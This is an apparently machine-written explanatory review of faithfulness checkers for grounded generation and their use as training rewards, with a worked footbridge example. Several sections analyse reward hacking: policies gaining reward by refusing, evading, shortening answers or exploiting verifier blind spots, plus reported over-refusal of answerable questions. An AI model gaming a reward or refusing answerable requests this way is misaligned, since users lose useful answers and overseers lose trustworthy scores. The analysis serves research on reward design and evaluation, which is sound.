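# Sentence-level faithfulness checking and its use as a reward for grounded generation

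## Grounded answers, faithfulness and refusals: the basic terms

Grounded generation means writing an answer that should rest only on documents supplied with the request. For example, a lawyer might give a contract to a language model (a program that writes text by predicting, piece by piece, what comes next) and ask about the notice period. Or a search service might fetch a few web pages and pass them to a model with the user's question, which is called retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. In both cases the user wants what is in the documents, but the model has also learned a lot from other sources during training, and some of it is wrong or out of date.

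In *RAGTruth* (Niu, Wu and colleagues, 2024), annotators read 17,790 answers that six models had written from supplied text, and marked at least one unsupported passage in 43.1% of them. Those models, which include GPT-4 and Llama 2, are old now, but researchers have kept working on the problem. They build models that check an answer against its source, and use the checker's verdicts as a reward when they train the model that writes the answers. If the number of unsupported statements then falls, the writing model may have learned to represent its source more accurately, but it may also have started to say less, copy more, or decline to answer more often.

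### One notice and four sentences

Take an invented notice from a town council:

> The Harbour Street footbridge closed on 3 March after inspectors found corrosion in two of its cables. Repairs begin in May and will take about ten weeks. The council has set aside £400,000 for the work. Cyclists should use the Mill Lane crossing until the bridge reopens.

A resident asks why the bridge closed and how long the repairs will take. A model replies with four sentences:

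1. The footbridge closed in March after inspectors found corrosion in two of its cables.
2. The repairs will take about six weeks.
3. Engineers will replace the damaged cables with galvanised steel.
4. I hope this helps you plan your journeys across town.

The notice supports the corrosion sentence and contradicts the six-week figure. The claim about galvanised steel is plausible and may be correct, but the notice neither supports nor contradicts it. The closing pleasantry makes no claim about the bridge, so it needs no support.

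A *claim* is a single checkable assertion, and one sentence may contain several. The corrosion sentence, for example, gives a month, a cause and a number of cables. A source *entails* a claim when a reader who accepts the source must also accept the claim. An answer is *faithful* when its source supports everything it asserts. A *verifier* is any model that decides whether a source supports a text, and a *judge* is a verifier made by prompting or further training a general language model. Some verifiers check whole answers, while others check individual sentences or claims. Others mark *spans*, the exact stretches of words that lack support, which here would be "six weeks" and the whole steel sentence.

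Faithfulness does not depend on whether the source is right. If the council mistyped and the contractor really needs six weeks, the six-week sentence is true but still unfaithful. *The Map of Misbelief* (2025) gives an example of the same situation, in which the source dates Google's founding to 2001 and the answer correctly says 1998. Agreement with the world is called *factuality*, and researchers use the word "hallucination" for failures of either faithfulness or factuality. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the confusion with a passage that puts Sherlock Holmes at 221B Baker Street. Asked where Holmes lives, a model replies that he is fictional and has no real address. A summarization researcher might call that reply a hallucination, but a researcher in general question answering might not.

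Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026) define both standards in *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*. An answer is unfaithful if it contains any claim c that the reference text R does not entail (R ⊭ c). It is factually incorrect only if R contradicts a claim (R ⊨ ¬c) or if some specific claim in it is untrue. A true sentence about steel would therefore make the reply unfaithful without making it false. The choice of rule changes verdicts. On 900 answers that people had labelled for factual correctness, most judges agreed better with the human labels, and raised fewer false alarms, when the prompt asked about correctness instead of faithfulness.

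The notation also separates contradiction (R ⊨ ¬c) from addition, where R neither supports nor contradicts the claim. Older papers call these intrinsic and extrinsic hallucination, and Niu and colleagues call them conflict and baseless information. Researchers disagree about whether an addition that might be true should count as an error. Liu and colleagues would label a claim "unknown" if nobody can evaluate it. Niu and colleagues count it as a hallucination, because models often get such details wrong and RAG applications usually instruct them not to supply facts without a reference. The stricter reading seems right for grounded generation, since the user asked for what the documents contain.

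The distinction matters in practice because a checker can catch most errors of one kind and miss most of the other. The detector in *Hallucination Span Detection with Input-Side Evidence Alignment* (2026) caught 75.8% of obvious additions and 82.9% of subtle ones, but only 15.8% of obvious contradictions and 18.3% of subtle ones. A plausible reason is that added material looks unlike anything in the input, whereas "six weeks" looks a lot like "ten weeks". A model trained against such a detector could learn to stop adding details such as galvanised steel but still get the number of weeks wrong.

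### Refusing, abstaining and evading

A *refusal* is any reply that declines to answer. It is a *justified abstention* if the model declines because the source does not contain the answer, as when the resident asks who designed the bridge. *RefusalBench* (2025) lists further grounds for justified abstention. "Why did the council demolish the bridge?" rests on a false premise. "What does the council spend on an average bridge repair?" asks for a figure at the wrong scale, since the notice gives the budget for only one repair. But a model that declines to give the length of the repairs has failed, because the notice gives it as "about ten weeks". An *evasive answer* is a less obvious failure. For example, "The bridge closed because of a problem, and the repairs will take some time" is entirely faithful to the notice but too vague to be useful.

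A low hallucination rate means little unless we also know how often the model finds the right answers. In *Not All Needles Are Found*, Ebrahimzadeh and Salili (2026) planted invented facts in Balzac's novels and asked four models about them, with and without an instruction not to make anything up. With the instruction, ChatGPT-5-mini's faithfulness score (100% means no fabrications) rose from 74.1% to 89.8%, but its success at extracting facts from the text fell from 96.4% to 90.3%. At the longest text the model could take, faithfulness rose from 73% to 90% and extraction fell from 89% to 72%. Ebrahimzadeh and Salili call this effect "Faithfulness Masking" and point out that a model that refused every question would score 100% on faithfulness. A gain in faithfulness doesn't always come with a large loss in extraction. With the same instruction, Deepseek-v3.2-chat gained 4.5 points in faithfulness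 and lost 0.7 points in extraction.

Counting refusals requires care. *MARO* (2026) compares question-answering systems on Korean policy reports, using 90 questions the reports answer and ten they do not. One system refused all ten unanswerable questions, but also 18 or 19 of the answerable ones in each run. Another mostly hedged on the unanswerable questions, so whether it seems cautious or reckless depends on whether a hedge counts as an abstention. The automatic judge's abstention field matched human verdicts in only 45 of 80 cases.

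*Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (Franzone, Noël and colleagues, 2026) uses this distinction in its labels. A judge first marks each legal answer as attempted, abstained or unusable, then grades only the attempts for support, correctness and completeness. An abstention ranks above any attempt when the retrieved passages lack the answer. If the passages contain it, any attempt ranks above an abstention, even one that contradicts them. This ordering would place the flawed reply about the footbridge above a refusal, which is debatable, especially for legal questions.

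The *hallucination rate* also needs a unit and a named judge. It can be the share of answers with at least one unsupported claim or the share of claims that lack support, and even raw counts at the two levels can rank models differently. In *RAGTruth*, Llama-2-13B wrote fewer answers with unsupported spans than Llama-2-7B (1,677 against 1,832, out of 2,965 each) but more unsupported spans in total (3,799 against 3,302). Refusals also affect the two rates differently. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (2026) measures how often models invent names of software packages when they write code. A refusal names no package, so it lowers the rate per answer but is not counted in the rate per mention. In that study, refusals ranged from 1.27% of one model's answers to 31.51% of another's.

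### From verdicts to one score

Ranking or training models requires turning the verdicts into a number. The strictest rule gives a reply 1 if every claim passes and 0 otherwise, so the footbridge reply scores 0. *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard* (Jacovi, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses this rule but exempts claims that need no grounding.

A less strict rule scores an answer by the fraction of its sentences that are supported. One of the three sentences that need support has it, so the score is 0.33. If the pleasantry counts as a pass, the score is two out of four, or 0.5, and a model can then raise its score by adding pleasantries.

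The remaining rule penalizes an answer by the share of its text that is unsupported. *HARPO* (Yu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gives a score of 1 when the verifier flags nothing, and otherwise minus the flagged length divided by the length of the answer. The footbridge reply has 40 words. If the verifier flags both faulty sentences in full, it flags 16 words and the score is −0.40. If it flags only "six weeks" and the steel sentence, it flags 11 words and the score is −0.275.

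| Reply to the resident | All or nothing | Fraction supported | Share-of-text penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| The four sentences above | 0 | 0.33 | −0.40 |
| Corrosion sentence, plus "Repairs will take about ten weeks." | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Corrosion sentence alone | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| "The bridge closed because of a problem, and the repairs will take some time." | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| "I'm sorry, I can't help with that." | 1 | undefined (0 of 0) | 1 |

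Only the reply that mentions both the corrosion and the ten weeks does what the resident asked, but the half answer and the evasive one get the same marks as it does under every rule. The refusal does too, except that under the fraction rule it scores zero out of zero, and its mark depends on what value the designer gives that.

Longer answers score even lower. Suppose the source supports each claim with probability 0.99, independently of the others. An answer with n claims then passes the all-or-nothing test with probability 0.99ⁿ, which is 95% for five claims and 82% for twenty. A model can therefore raise its pass rate by 13 points by cutting its answers from twenty claims to five, without making any claim more likely to be supported. The share-of-text penalty creates nearly the same incentive. If the claims are equally long, its average score is the probability that no claim is flagged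 minus the average share of text flagged, which is 0.94 for five claims and 0.81 for twenty. The fraction of claims supported averages 0.99 at any length, which removes the incentive, but an answer with one unsupported claim in twenty still scores 0.95.

The formula assumes that errors are independent, but real errors cluster, since one misread table can make five claims wrong. Long answers would then pass somewhat more often than the formula predicts. But the verifier's false alarms also accumulate across claims. If it wrongly flags 1% of good claims, a perfectly faithful answer with twenty claims fails 18% of the time.

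*HalluScore* (2026) provides some loose evidence of the length effect. Claude Opus, which wrote about 25 words per answer, gave more partly wrong answers than GPT-o3, which wrote about five. However, the questions were factual, and the two models differ in many ways besides answer length.

### Measuring the verifier

Suppose a verifier checks 100 claims, ten of which are unsupported. It flags eight claims as unsupported, and six of those flags are correct. Its *precision* on unsupported claims is the share of its flags that are correct, 6/8 or 0.75. Its *recall* is the share of unsupported claims that it flags, 6/10 or 0.60. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, here 0.67. F1 for the supported claims is 0.97, and *macro-F1* is the plain average of the two F1 scores, 0.82.

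Macro-F1 is useful because a verifier can have high accuracy while catching few or no unsupported claims. If 90 of 100 claims are supported, a verifier that approves all 100 is 90% accurate, but its F1 on unsupported claims is 0 and its macro-F1 is 0.47. When Jacovi and colleagues tested prompts for their judges, GPT-4o with one of the templates reached 83.74% accuracy while passing 98.39% of the ungrounded answers. Its F1 was 91.13 on grounded answers and 2.94 on ungrounded ones, for a macro-F1 of 47.04.

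### Training on the score

In reinforcement learning, the model being trained, called the *policy*, writes answers and receives a reward for each one. Training then makes highly rewarded answers more likely and poorly rewarded ones less likely, without needing reference answers for the model to copy. If another model's score provides the reward, that model is called the *reward model*. *Reward hacking* means raising the score without improving the quality it was supposed to measure.

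A common method is group-relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. It goes like this:

1. The policy writes a group of answers to the same prompt (64 in *DeepSeekMath*).
2. The reward model scores each one.
3. The algorithm subtracts the group's mean from each score and divides by the group's standard deviation, a measure of spread. The result is the answer's *advantage*.
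4. The update raises the probability of the words in answers with a positive advantage and lowers it for the rest, with a cap that removes the incentive for large jumps.

PPO, an earlier method, trains a second network, typically about as large as the policy, to estimate the expected score. GRPO uses the group's mean score instead, which saves the memory the second network would need.

Suppose the policy writes four replies to the resident, and an all-or-nothing verifier scores them. The full, correct reply and a flat refusal each get 1. The four-sentence reply about six weeks and galvanised steel gets 0, as does a reply that invents a reopening date. The mean is 0.5, and so is the standard deviation (dividing by the group size, as in *expo* (2026)). The correct reply and the refusal therefore each get an advantage of +1, and the other two get −1, so training encourages the refusal as much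 as the correct reply. Refusing is also the safer habit for the policy to learn, since it never risks a flagged claim on the next prompt.

When all the answers in a group score the same, every advantage is zero and the group provides no training signal. All-or-nothing scoring makes this common on hard tasks. If each claim holds with probability 0.9, a twenty-claim answer passes 12% of the time, and in about 60% of groups of four no answer passes. Partial credit would help there, and it did in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents*, in which Jayadas, Plaat and colleagues (2026) trained a model of 0.8 billion parameters to answer questions from retrieved Wikipedia text. Of their three reward designs, the one that rewarded only exact matches did worst on every random seed, even when they measured performance by exact matches. They also cite a study of larger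 models with the opposite result, in which partial credit did worse because the policy stopped giving final answers.

Dividing by the spread means that scores of 0.95, 0.95, 0.95 and 1 produce the same advantages as 0, 0, 0 and 1. Once a policy is nearly faithful, a single false alarm from the verifier can therefore influence an update as strongly as a real fabrication.

To limit the damage from a flawed reward, GRPO also penalizes the policy for drifting from a reference model, usually a frozen copy of the starting model. The penalty is a weight, β, times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much the two models' word probabilities differ. The usual estimate for each word is r − ln r − 1, where r is the reference model's probability for that word divided by the policy's. If the two probabilities are equal, r is 1 and the estimate is zero. If the policy has doubled a word's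 probability from 10% to 20%, r is 0.5 and the estimate is 0.19.

Practice varies widely. *DeepSeekMath* set β to 0.04. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) used 0.001 and replaced the reference model with the current policy every 400 steps. *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025) omits the penalty to encourage exploration. *DeepSeek-R1* also avoided learned reward models for reasoning tasks, having found them prone to reward hacking in large-scale training, and checked mathematical answers by rule instead. Rule-based checks rarely work for free-form answers drawn from documents, because deciding whether a source supports a sentence usually takes a learned model.

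The KL penalty also does little to prevent refusals. Suppose the starting model refuses 5% of the time, and training raises that to 50% without changing its other answers. The divergence over the whole answer is about 0.83, so with β at 0.04 the penalty is about 0.03, which is small compared with advantages of plus or minus 1. The penalty would be far larger for gibberish, which the starting model almost never writes.

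## MiniCheck and later small models that check claims against a document

Training a policy on a verifier's verdicts requires a very large number of checks. If the policy writes 64 answers to each of 10,000 prompts, with ten claims per answer, the verifier has to make 6.4 million checks. Seo, Han and colleagues (2025) call it impractical to use large models at this scale in *Verifying the Verifiers*. Researchers have therefore tried to build small verifiers that are about as accurate as the large ones.

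### How a checker works and where it fails

Most checkers follow some version of the same procedure. They split the answer into claims, replace pronouns with what they refer to, find the passage that bears on each claim, decide whether it supports the claim, and combine the verdicts. Suppose a cyclist asks about the Harbour Street footbridge, and a model replies:

> The repairs will take at least ten weeks. Until the footbridge reopens, cyclists should cross at Mill Lane. It should be open to them again in July or August.

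The split can go wrong in the first sentence by dropping "at least" and producing the claim "The repairs will take ten weeks". The notice says "about ten weeks", which allows for nine, so the original sentence lacks support, but the shortened claim will probably pass. Dropping a qualifier can also lead a strict verifier to reject a faithful answer, for example if the answer says "about ten weeks" and the split loses "about".

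The pronoun "it" in the last sentence could also cause an error. It refers to the footbridge, but Mill Lane is nearer, so a program that picks the nearer name will check whether Mill Lane reopens in the summer. Even with the right name filled in, the claim depends on two sentences of the notice. One gives the timing of the repairs, and the other implies that cyclists can use the bridge once it reopens. Neither is sufficient alone, so a checker that compares the claim with one sentence at a time will miss the combined support.

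The verifier then has to do arithmetic. Ten weeks from 1 May is 10 July, and ten weeks from 31 May is 9 August, so "July or August" is a fair inference, although neither month appears in the notice. A strict reader could object that the notice includes no promise to reopen the bridge as soon as the repairs end. People disagree about claims like this, which causes problems when their labels are later used to test verifiers.

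*RT4CHART* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) checks each claim twice to handle evidence scattered across a document. In its example, a subscription policy gives three facts in separate sentences: only the free trial qualifies for an extension, only new users with a verified identity are eligible, and the extension lasts seven days. An answer combines all three. The first check divides the policy into overlapping pairs of sentences and, since no pair contains all three facts, labels the claim "not in context". The second check reads the whole policy, with the first verdict as a hint, and corrects the label to "entailed".

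The first check counts a claim as contradicted if any chunk contradicts it, even if all the others support it. It could therefore wrongly reject a claim that relies on an exception in one chunk to a general rule in another. The second check also protects against this error. An answer fails if any of its claims fails. On 408 relabelled answers from RAGTruth, this procedure reached an F1 of 0.776 at detecting unfaithful answers, compared with 0.424 for the best competitor. Most of the gain came from checking claims against chunks, and the second check helped only on some data.

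### From entailment classifiers to MiniCheck

The decision step predates chatbots, since researchers had long trained classifiers to predict whether one short text entails another. In *TRUE* (2022), Honovich and colleagues tested such classifiers for catching inconsistencies in generated text. In *FActScore* (2023), Min and colleagues split model-written biographies into atomic facts, each stating a single thing, and checked them one by one. This is thorough but slow. In *MiniCheck* (2024), Tang, Laban and Durrett note that a biography of 110 to 150 words contains 26 to 41 atomic facts, so checking each against five documents takes 130 to 205 verdicts.

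MiniCheck checks a whole sentence at once, which is difficult because one sentence can contain several facts, with the evidence for each spread over the document. In one of the paper's examples, a summary says that airlines blame weather and labour problems, which they say are beyond their control, and that experts disagree. The expert in the source accepts the excuse about weather and rejects only the one about labour. A classifier that looks for a general match between the texts would easily miss this difference.

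Tang and colleagues wrote training data to teach exactly this skill. Their first method starts from a human-written claim and builds documents around it:

1. GPT-3.5 splits the claim into atomic facts.
2. For each fact, GPT-4 writes two sentences that support it only in combination. For the fact that the footbridge closed on 3 March, they might be "The council closed the bridge the day after the inspection" and "The inspection took place on 2 March".
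3. GPT-4 writes a document that covers all the pairs. This document supports the claim.
4. GPT-4 writes further documents, each with one sentence missing. Without the date of the inspection, for instance, the document no longer establishes when the bridge closed. A further check by GPT-4 removes cases in which the fact still follows from what is left.
5. The atomic facts are merged in every possible combination, so that the same document supports some versions of the claim and not others.

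A classifier has to use both sentences of a pair to solve these examples. Matching words wouldn't be enough, because the supporting and non-supporting documents are nearly identical.

The second method starts from human-written documents, which are closer to the text the checker will be used on. Tang and colleagues divide each document into three parts, and GPT-4 summarizes each part in one sentence. They then delete sentences from a part, one at a time, and determine which facts in the summary the remaining text still supports. They also test each summary against the other two parts, which may give the same information in different words.

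The two methods produced 14,000 examples. Tang and colleagues added 21,000 entailment problems from the ANLI dataset, choosing ones that earlier classifiers had got wrong. They fine-tuned Flan-T5-large, which has 770 million parameters, on the combined data.

The MiniCheck paper introduced LLM-AggreFact, a benchmark that originally combined ten datasets, to test its checker. In each dataset, people had judged whether a document supports a claim, usually a sentence written by a language model. The documents include news, interviews, council meetings and web pages. The score is *balanced accuracy*, the average of the share of supported claims that a checker passes and the share of unsupported claims that it rejects, so a checker that passes everything scores 50%.

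MiniCheck scored 74.7%, against 75.3% for GPT-4 and 74.1% for Claude 3 Opus. AlignScore, the best earlier specialized model, scored 70.4%. The classifier from Honovich and colleagues scored 61.0%, despite having 11 billion parameters. Checking the 13,000 test claims cost $0.24 with MiniCheck and $107 with GPT-4. At those prices, 6.4 million checks against documents of similar length would cost about $120 with MiniCheck and $53,000 with GPT-4.

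Most of the improvement came from the synthetic data. Without them, the same model scored 59.9%. The elaborate method of constructing the data also mattered. When Tang and colleagues simply asked GPT-4 for documents that do and don't support a claim, models trained on the results did not learn to combine facts. The training labels were still imperfect. Three of the researchers labelled 80 of the examples themselves and settled their disagreements by discussion. The automatic labels matched the final verdicts about 79% of the time, compared with about 86% for the researchers' individual first labels.

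Tang and colleagues also tested whether the first two steps of the usual procedure are worth their cost. Splitting sentences into atomic facts raised GPT-4's score by 0.3 points and doubled the bill, and it lowered MiniCheck's score by 1.4 points. Restoring pronouns changed between 11% and 57% of the claims, depending on the dataset, but it didn't help GPT-4 and cost MiniCheck 0.6 points. (They still think it matters for finding the right document in the first place.)

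This seems to conflict with RT4CHART, where working claim by claim brought most of the gain. But RT4CHART starts from complete answers, while LLM-AggreFact already supplies single sentences, typically with two to four facts each. Most of the benefit probably comes from splitting answers into sentences. Splitting the sentences further helps locate an error but gives the splitter more chances to drop a qualifier.

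### Checkers that reason and explain

Seo and colleagues found that a later, seven-billion-parameter version of MiniCheck still struggled with claims that take several steps to verify. On HoVer, where a claim may depend on several Wikipedia articles, its macro-F1 was 74.9, compared with 85.3 for OpenAI's o1. On CoverBench, which includes financial tables and other complex formats, MiniCheck scored 59.3 and o1 scored 75.1.

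To close the gap, Seo and colleagues generated chains of facts. A model took a fact from one Wikipedia article ("computers can execute programs"), wrote a question about it, answered the question from another article, and then repeated these steps. It then wrote a claim that depended on the whole chain. To make unsupported claims, Seo and colleagues removed some of the articles or changed a detail. Adding 25,200 such examples to 57,000 from ANLI raised the score of their eight-billion-parameter model, ClearCheck, from 75.6 to 81.0 on HoVer and from 58.5 to 66.0 on CoverBench.

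The same study shows that large models are easy to underrate when their prompts contain only instructions, as they did in earlier comparisons. When Seo and colleagues added nine worked examples to the prompt, nearly every model improved, and o1 reached 88.7 overall, compared with 83.8 for ClearCheck and 81.2 for MiniCheck. A small checker that matches a large model given only instructions may therefore fall behind when the large model gets a better prompt.

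*HalluGuard* (Bergeron, Buhnila and colleagues, October 2025) presents a smaller model, with four billion parameters, that writes out its reasoning and a justification as well as a verdict. The team started with 86,024 web documents. Llama-3.3-70B rewrote each one in one of 18 styles and then wrote a claim about it. Half of the claims are grounded, a quarter contradict the document, and a quarter add something that can't be verified from it. For example, one document reports that Apple's shares hit a record after strong international sales. The contradicting claim is that the shares fell sharply, and the unverifiable one credits demand for the iPhone X in emerging markets.

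Qwen3-32B and the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B then judged each claim. Bergeron and colleagues assumed that the larger model's reply was better. They kept a pair of replies only if the larger model's verdict matched the intended label and two other models also preferred its reply. They used the remaining 75,360 pairs to train Qwen3-4B to favour the larger model's reply.

On LLM-AggreFact, which by then included RAGTruth, HalluGuard reached a balanced accuracy of 75.7%, compared with 77.4% for the seven-billion-parameter MiniCheck and 77.6% for Qwen3-32B, HalluGuard's teacher. On the RAGTruth part, HalluGuard and MiniCheck tied at 84.0%, but Qwen3-4B had already scored 83.7% there before this training. Written reasoning mattered far more. When Bergeron and colleagues turned it off, HalluGuard's average fell to 67.6%, and its RAGTruth score dropped by 21.8 points. The reasoning has to be generated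 for every check, which is a drawback for anyone who wants a reward that takes little compute.

FaithLens followed in December 2025. Si, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *FaithLens*, took public datasets of labelled claims and had DeepSeek-V3.2 write reasoning, an explanation and a verdict for each one. They then applied three filters. An example stays only if:

- the verdict matches the known label;
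- the explanation makes the model they are about to train, Llama-3.1-8B, more confident in the right label;
- showing the example to that model as a demonstration helps it with at least half of a varied set of test cases.

The filters cut the training data from 52,000 examples to 28,000. After fine-tuning the checker on explanations, Si and colleagues trained it further with GRPO, described in the previous section. Here the checker is the policy, and it earns 1 point for a correct verdict, 1 for correct formatting, and 1 if an untrained copy of Llama-3.1-8B reaches the right label when given the document, the claim and the explanation. The idea is that an explanation clear enough to guide a weaker model should also be useful to a person.

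An explanation might earn the last reward without pointing to any evidence, because firmly stating the right verdict could be enough to lead the weaker model to it. The results suggest that this did not ruin the explanations. When people compared FaithLens with GPT-4o on 120 cases, they found FaithLens more informative in 47% and GPT-4o in 12%. Removing the explanation reward lowered GPT-4.1's ratings of the explanations and reduced the average macro-F1 from 86.4 to 85.7.

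FaithLens's 86.4 was well above o3 (82.1) and the newer MiniCheck (80.7), but its lead over GPT-5.2 (86.1) is too small to mean much. GPT-5.2 did better on seven of the twelve datasets, including RAGTruth, and FaithLens on four. Checking 1,200 claims cost $0.10 with FaithLens and $15.30 with GPT-5.2.

| Checker | Parameters | Test and measure | Score | A large model on the same test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
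| MiniCheck | 0.77 billion | LLM-AggreFact, balanced accuracy | 74.7 | GPT-4: 75.3 |
| ClearCheck | 8 billion | Cleaned collection, macro-F1 | 83.8 | o1 with examples: 88.7 |
| HalluGuard | 4 billion | LLM-AggreFact with RAGTruth, balanced accuracy | 75.7 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet: 77.2 |
| FaithLens | 8 billion | Cleaned LLM-AggreFact and HoVer, macro-F1 | 86.4 | GPT-5.2: 86.1 |

The scores are comparable only within a row. FaithLens's score is eleven points higher than HalluGuard's, but the two scores use different measures, and Seo and colleagues had cleaned the test data.

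Work from 2026 gives some reason to doubt that checkers need special training. *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues, 2026) found that a plain prompted judge was competitive with trained detectors. It also found that artificial errors are much easier to detect than real ones. A fine-tuned classifier reached an F1 of 99.6% on a dataset of errors that a model had produced on request, but only 66% to 69% on errors that models had made naturally. Checkers trained on synthetic claims, as HalluGuard was, may therefore learn to recognize errors that are rare in practice. Another approach would take even less compute because it needs no verifier. It reads support from the writing model's own attention weights, which show how much the model draws on each part of the source. *From Attribution to Abstention* (Yan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) tested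 this on clinical summaries and found it only a little better than chance with a general-purpose model.

### RAGTruth and the trouble with labels

In RAGTruth, models answer everyday questions from three retrieved passages, describe a restaurant or bar from a structured record of its features and a few customer reviews, and summarize news articles. Annotators found unsupported material in 29.1% of the answers to questions, about 30% of the summaries and 68.6% of the business descriptions. The rate for descriptions is high partly because models often treat an empty field as "no". If the field for outdoor seating is empty, for example, the description may state that there is none.

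The annotators sorted the marked spans into conflicts and additions, and labeled each as obvious or subtle. In one case, a passage says 3D ultrasounds work best between 20 and 32 weeks of pregnancy, with the best pictures between 24 and 30. The answer recommends weeks 20 to 32 for the best pictures, which the annotators marked as an obvious conflict. *CORTEX* (2026) describes RAGTruth as the only public RAG benchmark with human-marked spans fine enough to test a detector word by word, which explains why so many papers still use it.

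Two annotators labelled each answer, and a third stepped in when they differed considerably. The pairs agreed 91.8% of the time on whether an answer contained an error, but only 78.8% of the time on which words were at fault. Later work suggests that they also missed many errors. A second team relabelled 408 of the answers as RAGTruth++, and the number of marked spans rose from 86 to 865, an increase that is hard to explain by stricter standards alone. While building RT4CHART, Yu and colleagues relabelled 2,675 answers and found 1.68 times more hallucination cases than the original labels. That figure deserves some caution, because two of them did the relabelling and the team was testing its own detector on the result.

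Missing labels distort detectors' scores. When Niu and colleagues prompted GPT-4-turbo to find unfaithful answers in RAGTruth, it caught 97.9% of them, but only 46.9% of its flags were correct by the original labels. Llama-2-13B, fine-tuned on RAGTruth, caught 80.7%, and 76.9% of its flags were correct. Some of GPT-4-turbo's apparent false alarms may have been real errors that the annotators missed, and some of the smaller model's advantage may have come from learning which errors they tended to miss. Missing labels can't be the whole explanation, because LLM judges do flag too much. In *LEMON* (2026), Qwen2.5-32B marked spans in new answers following RAGTruth's instructions, and a manual check of a small sample found mostly false alarms and few clear misses.

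Seo and colleagues looked for bad labels across 14 datasets, including RAGTruth. They ran four large models on 1,749 claims and picked out 344 cases where a model's answer differed from the human label and its reasoning passed three further checks. The model was wrong in 68 of these cases, the label was wrong in 117, and 159 were ambiguous. The mislabeled and ambiguous cases make up 16% of the 1,749 claims. The researchers warn against applying that figure to the original datasets, because they had already filtered and rebalanced the claims.

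Many of the ambiguous cases depend on what a reader may assume. One document calls a football club "United", and the claim calls it the "Red Devils". Readers who know that both names refer to Manchester United will say the document supports the claim, but others may not. Some cases involve rounding, such as 1,000.3 in the document and 1,000 in the claim. Even among Seo and colleagues, the two reviewers of each case initially agreed only 52.4% of the time.

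After the cleaning, the newer MiniCheck fell from second place to fifth, behind o1 and two other reasoning models that had ranked below it. However, the cleaning covered only cases where a model disagreed with the label, so any wrong label that all four models agreed with stayed in the test. Scores on the cleaned test, including FaithLens's 86.4, are therefore probably too high.

Ordinary disagreement among judges is also common. In Pham, Le and Luu's *GRACE* (2026), three models all agreed on 79.2% of reasoning steps. A checker trained on the labels could average out random disagreements, but Chen and colleagues found that detectors perform significantly worse when the errors depend on the example, as they do when labellers repeatedly mislabel the same kinds of claim.

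### What errors do to a reward

A verifier can improve answers by choosing among them, without retraining the models that wrote them. Niu and colleagues took pairs of answers to 450 prompts, from two models that hallucinated at similar rates, and used their fine-tuned detector to pick one from each pair. With random choice, 52.4% of the answers contained unsupported material. Choosing the answer with fewer flagged spans lowered the rate to 41.1%. Accepting only answers with no flagged spans lowered it to 19.3%, but left 122 prompts without an acceptable answer.

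Choosing at random gives about 214 faithful answers, and choosing the answer with fewer flags raises that to about 265. The strict rule also gives about 265, so its much lower hallucination rate comes entirely from leaving the other 122 prompts unanswered.

During training, the verifier's mistakes also affect what the policy learns to write. Suppose the policy writes four replies about the footbridge and the reward is all-or-nothing. The best reply gives the cause and length of the repairs and works out that the bridge should reopen in July or August, but it fails because the verifier wrongly flags the months. The second says the repairs will take six weeks, which is wrong, but it passes because the verifier misses the error. The third mentions only the corrosion and passes. The fourth invents a detail about galvanised steel and fails. The second and third replies get an advantage of +1,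 and the first and fourth get −1, so the update makes the wrong figure and the incomplete answer more likely and the best reply less likely.

HalluGuard's results on RAGTruth give realistic error rates. It caught 984 unsupported claims and missed 282, so an unsupported claim passes 22% of the time. It passed 13,649 supported claims and wrongly flagged 1,396, so a supported claim passes 91% of the time. If the errors were random, the policy would still do better by being faithful, but it would learn more slowly because the gap between the pass rates would be 68 points instead of a perfect checker's 100.

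The form of the reward determines which kind of verifier mistake does more harm. Suppose a claim earns 1 point if it passes, loses 1 if it fails, and earns nothing if left out. With a perfect verifier, the policy gains on average by including any claim that is more than 50% likely to be supported. With HalluGuard's error rates, that threshold falls to about 41%, because the verifier misses enough errors that including some probably unsupported claims raises the expected reward. An all-or-nothing reward instead favours short answers, because each extra claim adds another chance of a false alarm. At HalluGuard's rate, a perfectly faithful answer with ten claims would pass only 38% of the time if false alarms were independent.

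Real verifiers' errors are worse than random ones because the policy can learn where they occur. If a verifier overlooks contradictions, the policy still gets full reward for wrong numbers. If a verifier tends to flag claims that combine two passages or involve a calculation, the policy can avoid the penalty by staying close to the source's wording. In both cases, the hallucination rate measured by that verifier would fall.

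As training reduces the number of unsupported claims, false alarms also make up a larger share of the verifier's flags. In HalluGuard's test, about 8% of the claims lacked support, and 59% of its flags were false alarms. If training reduced the unsupported share to 2% and the verifier's error rates stayed the same, about 85% of the flags would be false alarms, so most of the penalties would fall on supported claims.

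## FACTS Grounding: scoring long answers against a supplied document

A verifier's mistakes distort benchmark scores as well as rewards. Jacovi and colleagues designed the original version of FACTS Grounding, which Google DeepMind (2024) launched with a public leaderboard. The benchmark ranks models by how often their long answers stay within a supplied document. Large general models judge the answers, and a separate test is meant to stop models from gaining points by being evasive. Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues (2025) replaced the judges a year later in *The FACTS Leaderboard*, and scores fell sharply.

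### The prompts

Human annotators wrote the benchmark's 1,719 prompts. Of these, 860 are public and 859 are private so that developers can't train models on them. Each prompt has three parts: a document or set of reviews from the web, a request, and an instruction to answer only from the supplied text. The request is to answer a question, summarize the text or rewrite it. The documents cover finance, technology, retail, medicine and law.

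One prompt pairs an article about a robot that cleans skyscraper windows with a question about how such robots work and what they mean for window washers. Another pairs a text on medical marijuana prosecutions with a question about what the First Circuit, a US appeals court, concluded. Some prompts also specify the format. In one, the question is only "which famous economists are mentioned?", but the instruction requires headed sections with exactly three bullet points in each. To follow it, a model may have to write three points about an economist whom the document barely mentions, which encourages it to add details from memory.

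The longest documents have 32,000 tokens (the word pieces that models read and write), or roughly 24,000 words, but the average is only 2,500 tokens. The scores therefore mostly reflect how models handle fairly short documents, and Jacovi and colleagues don't report scores by document length.

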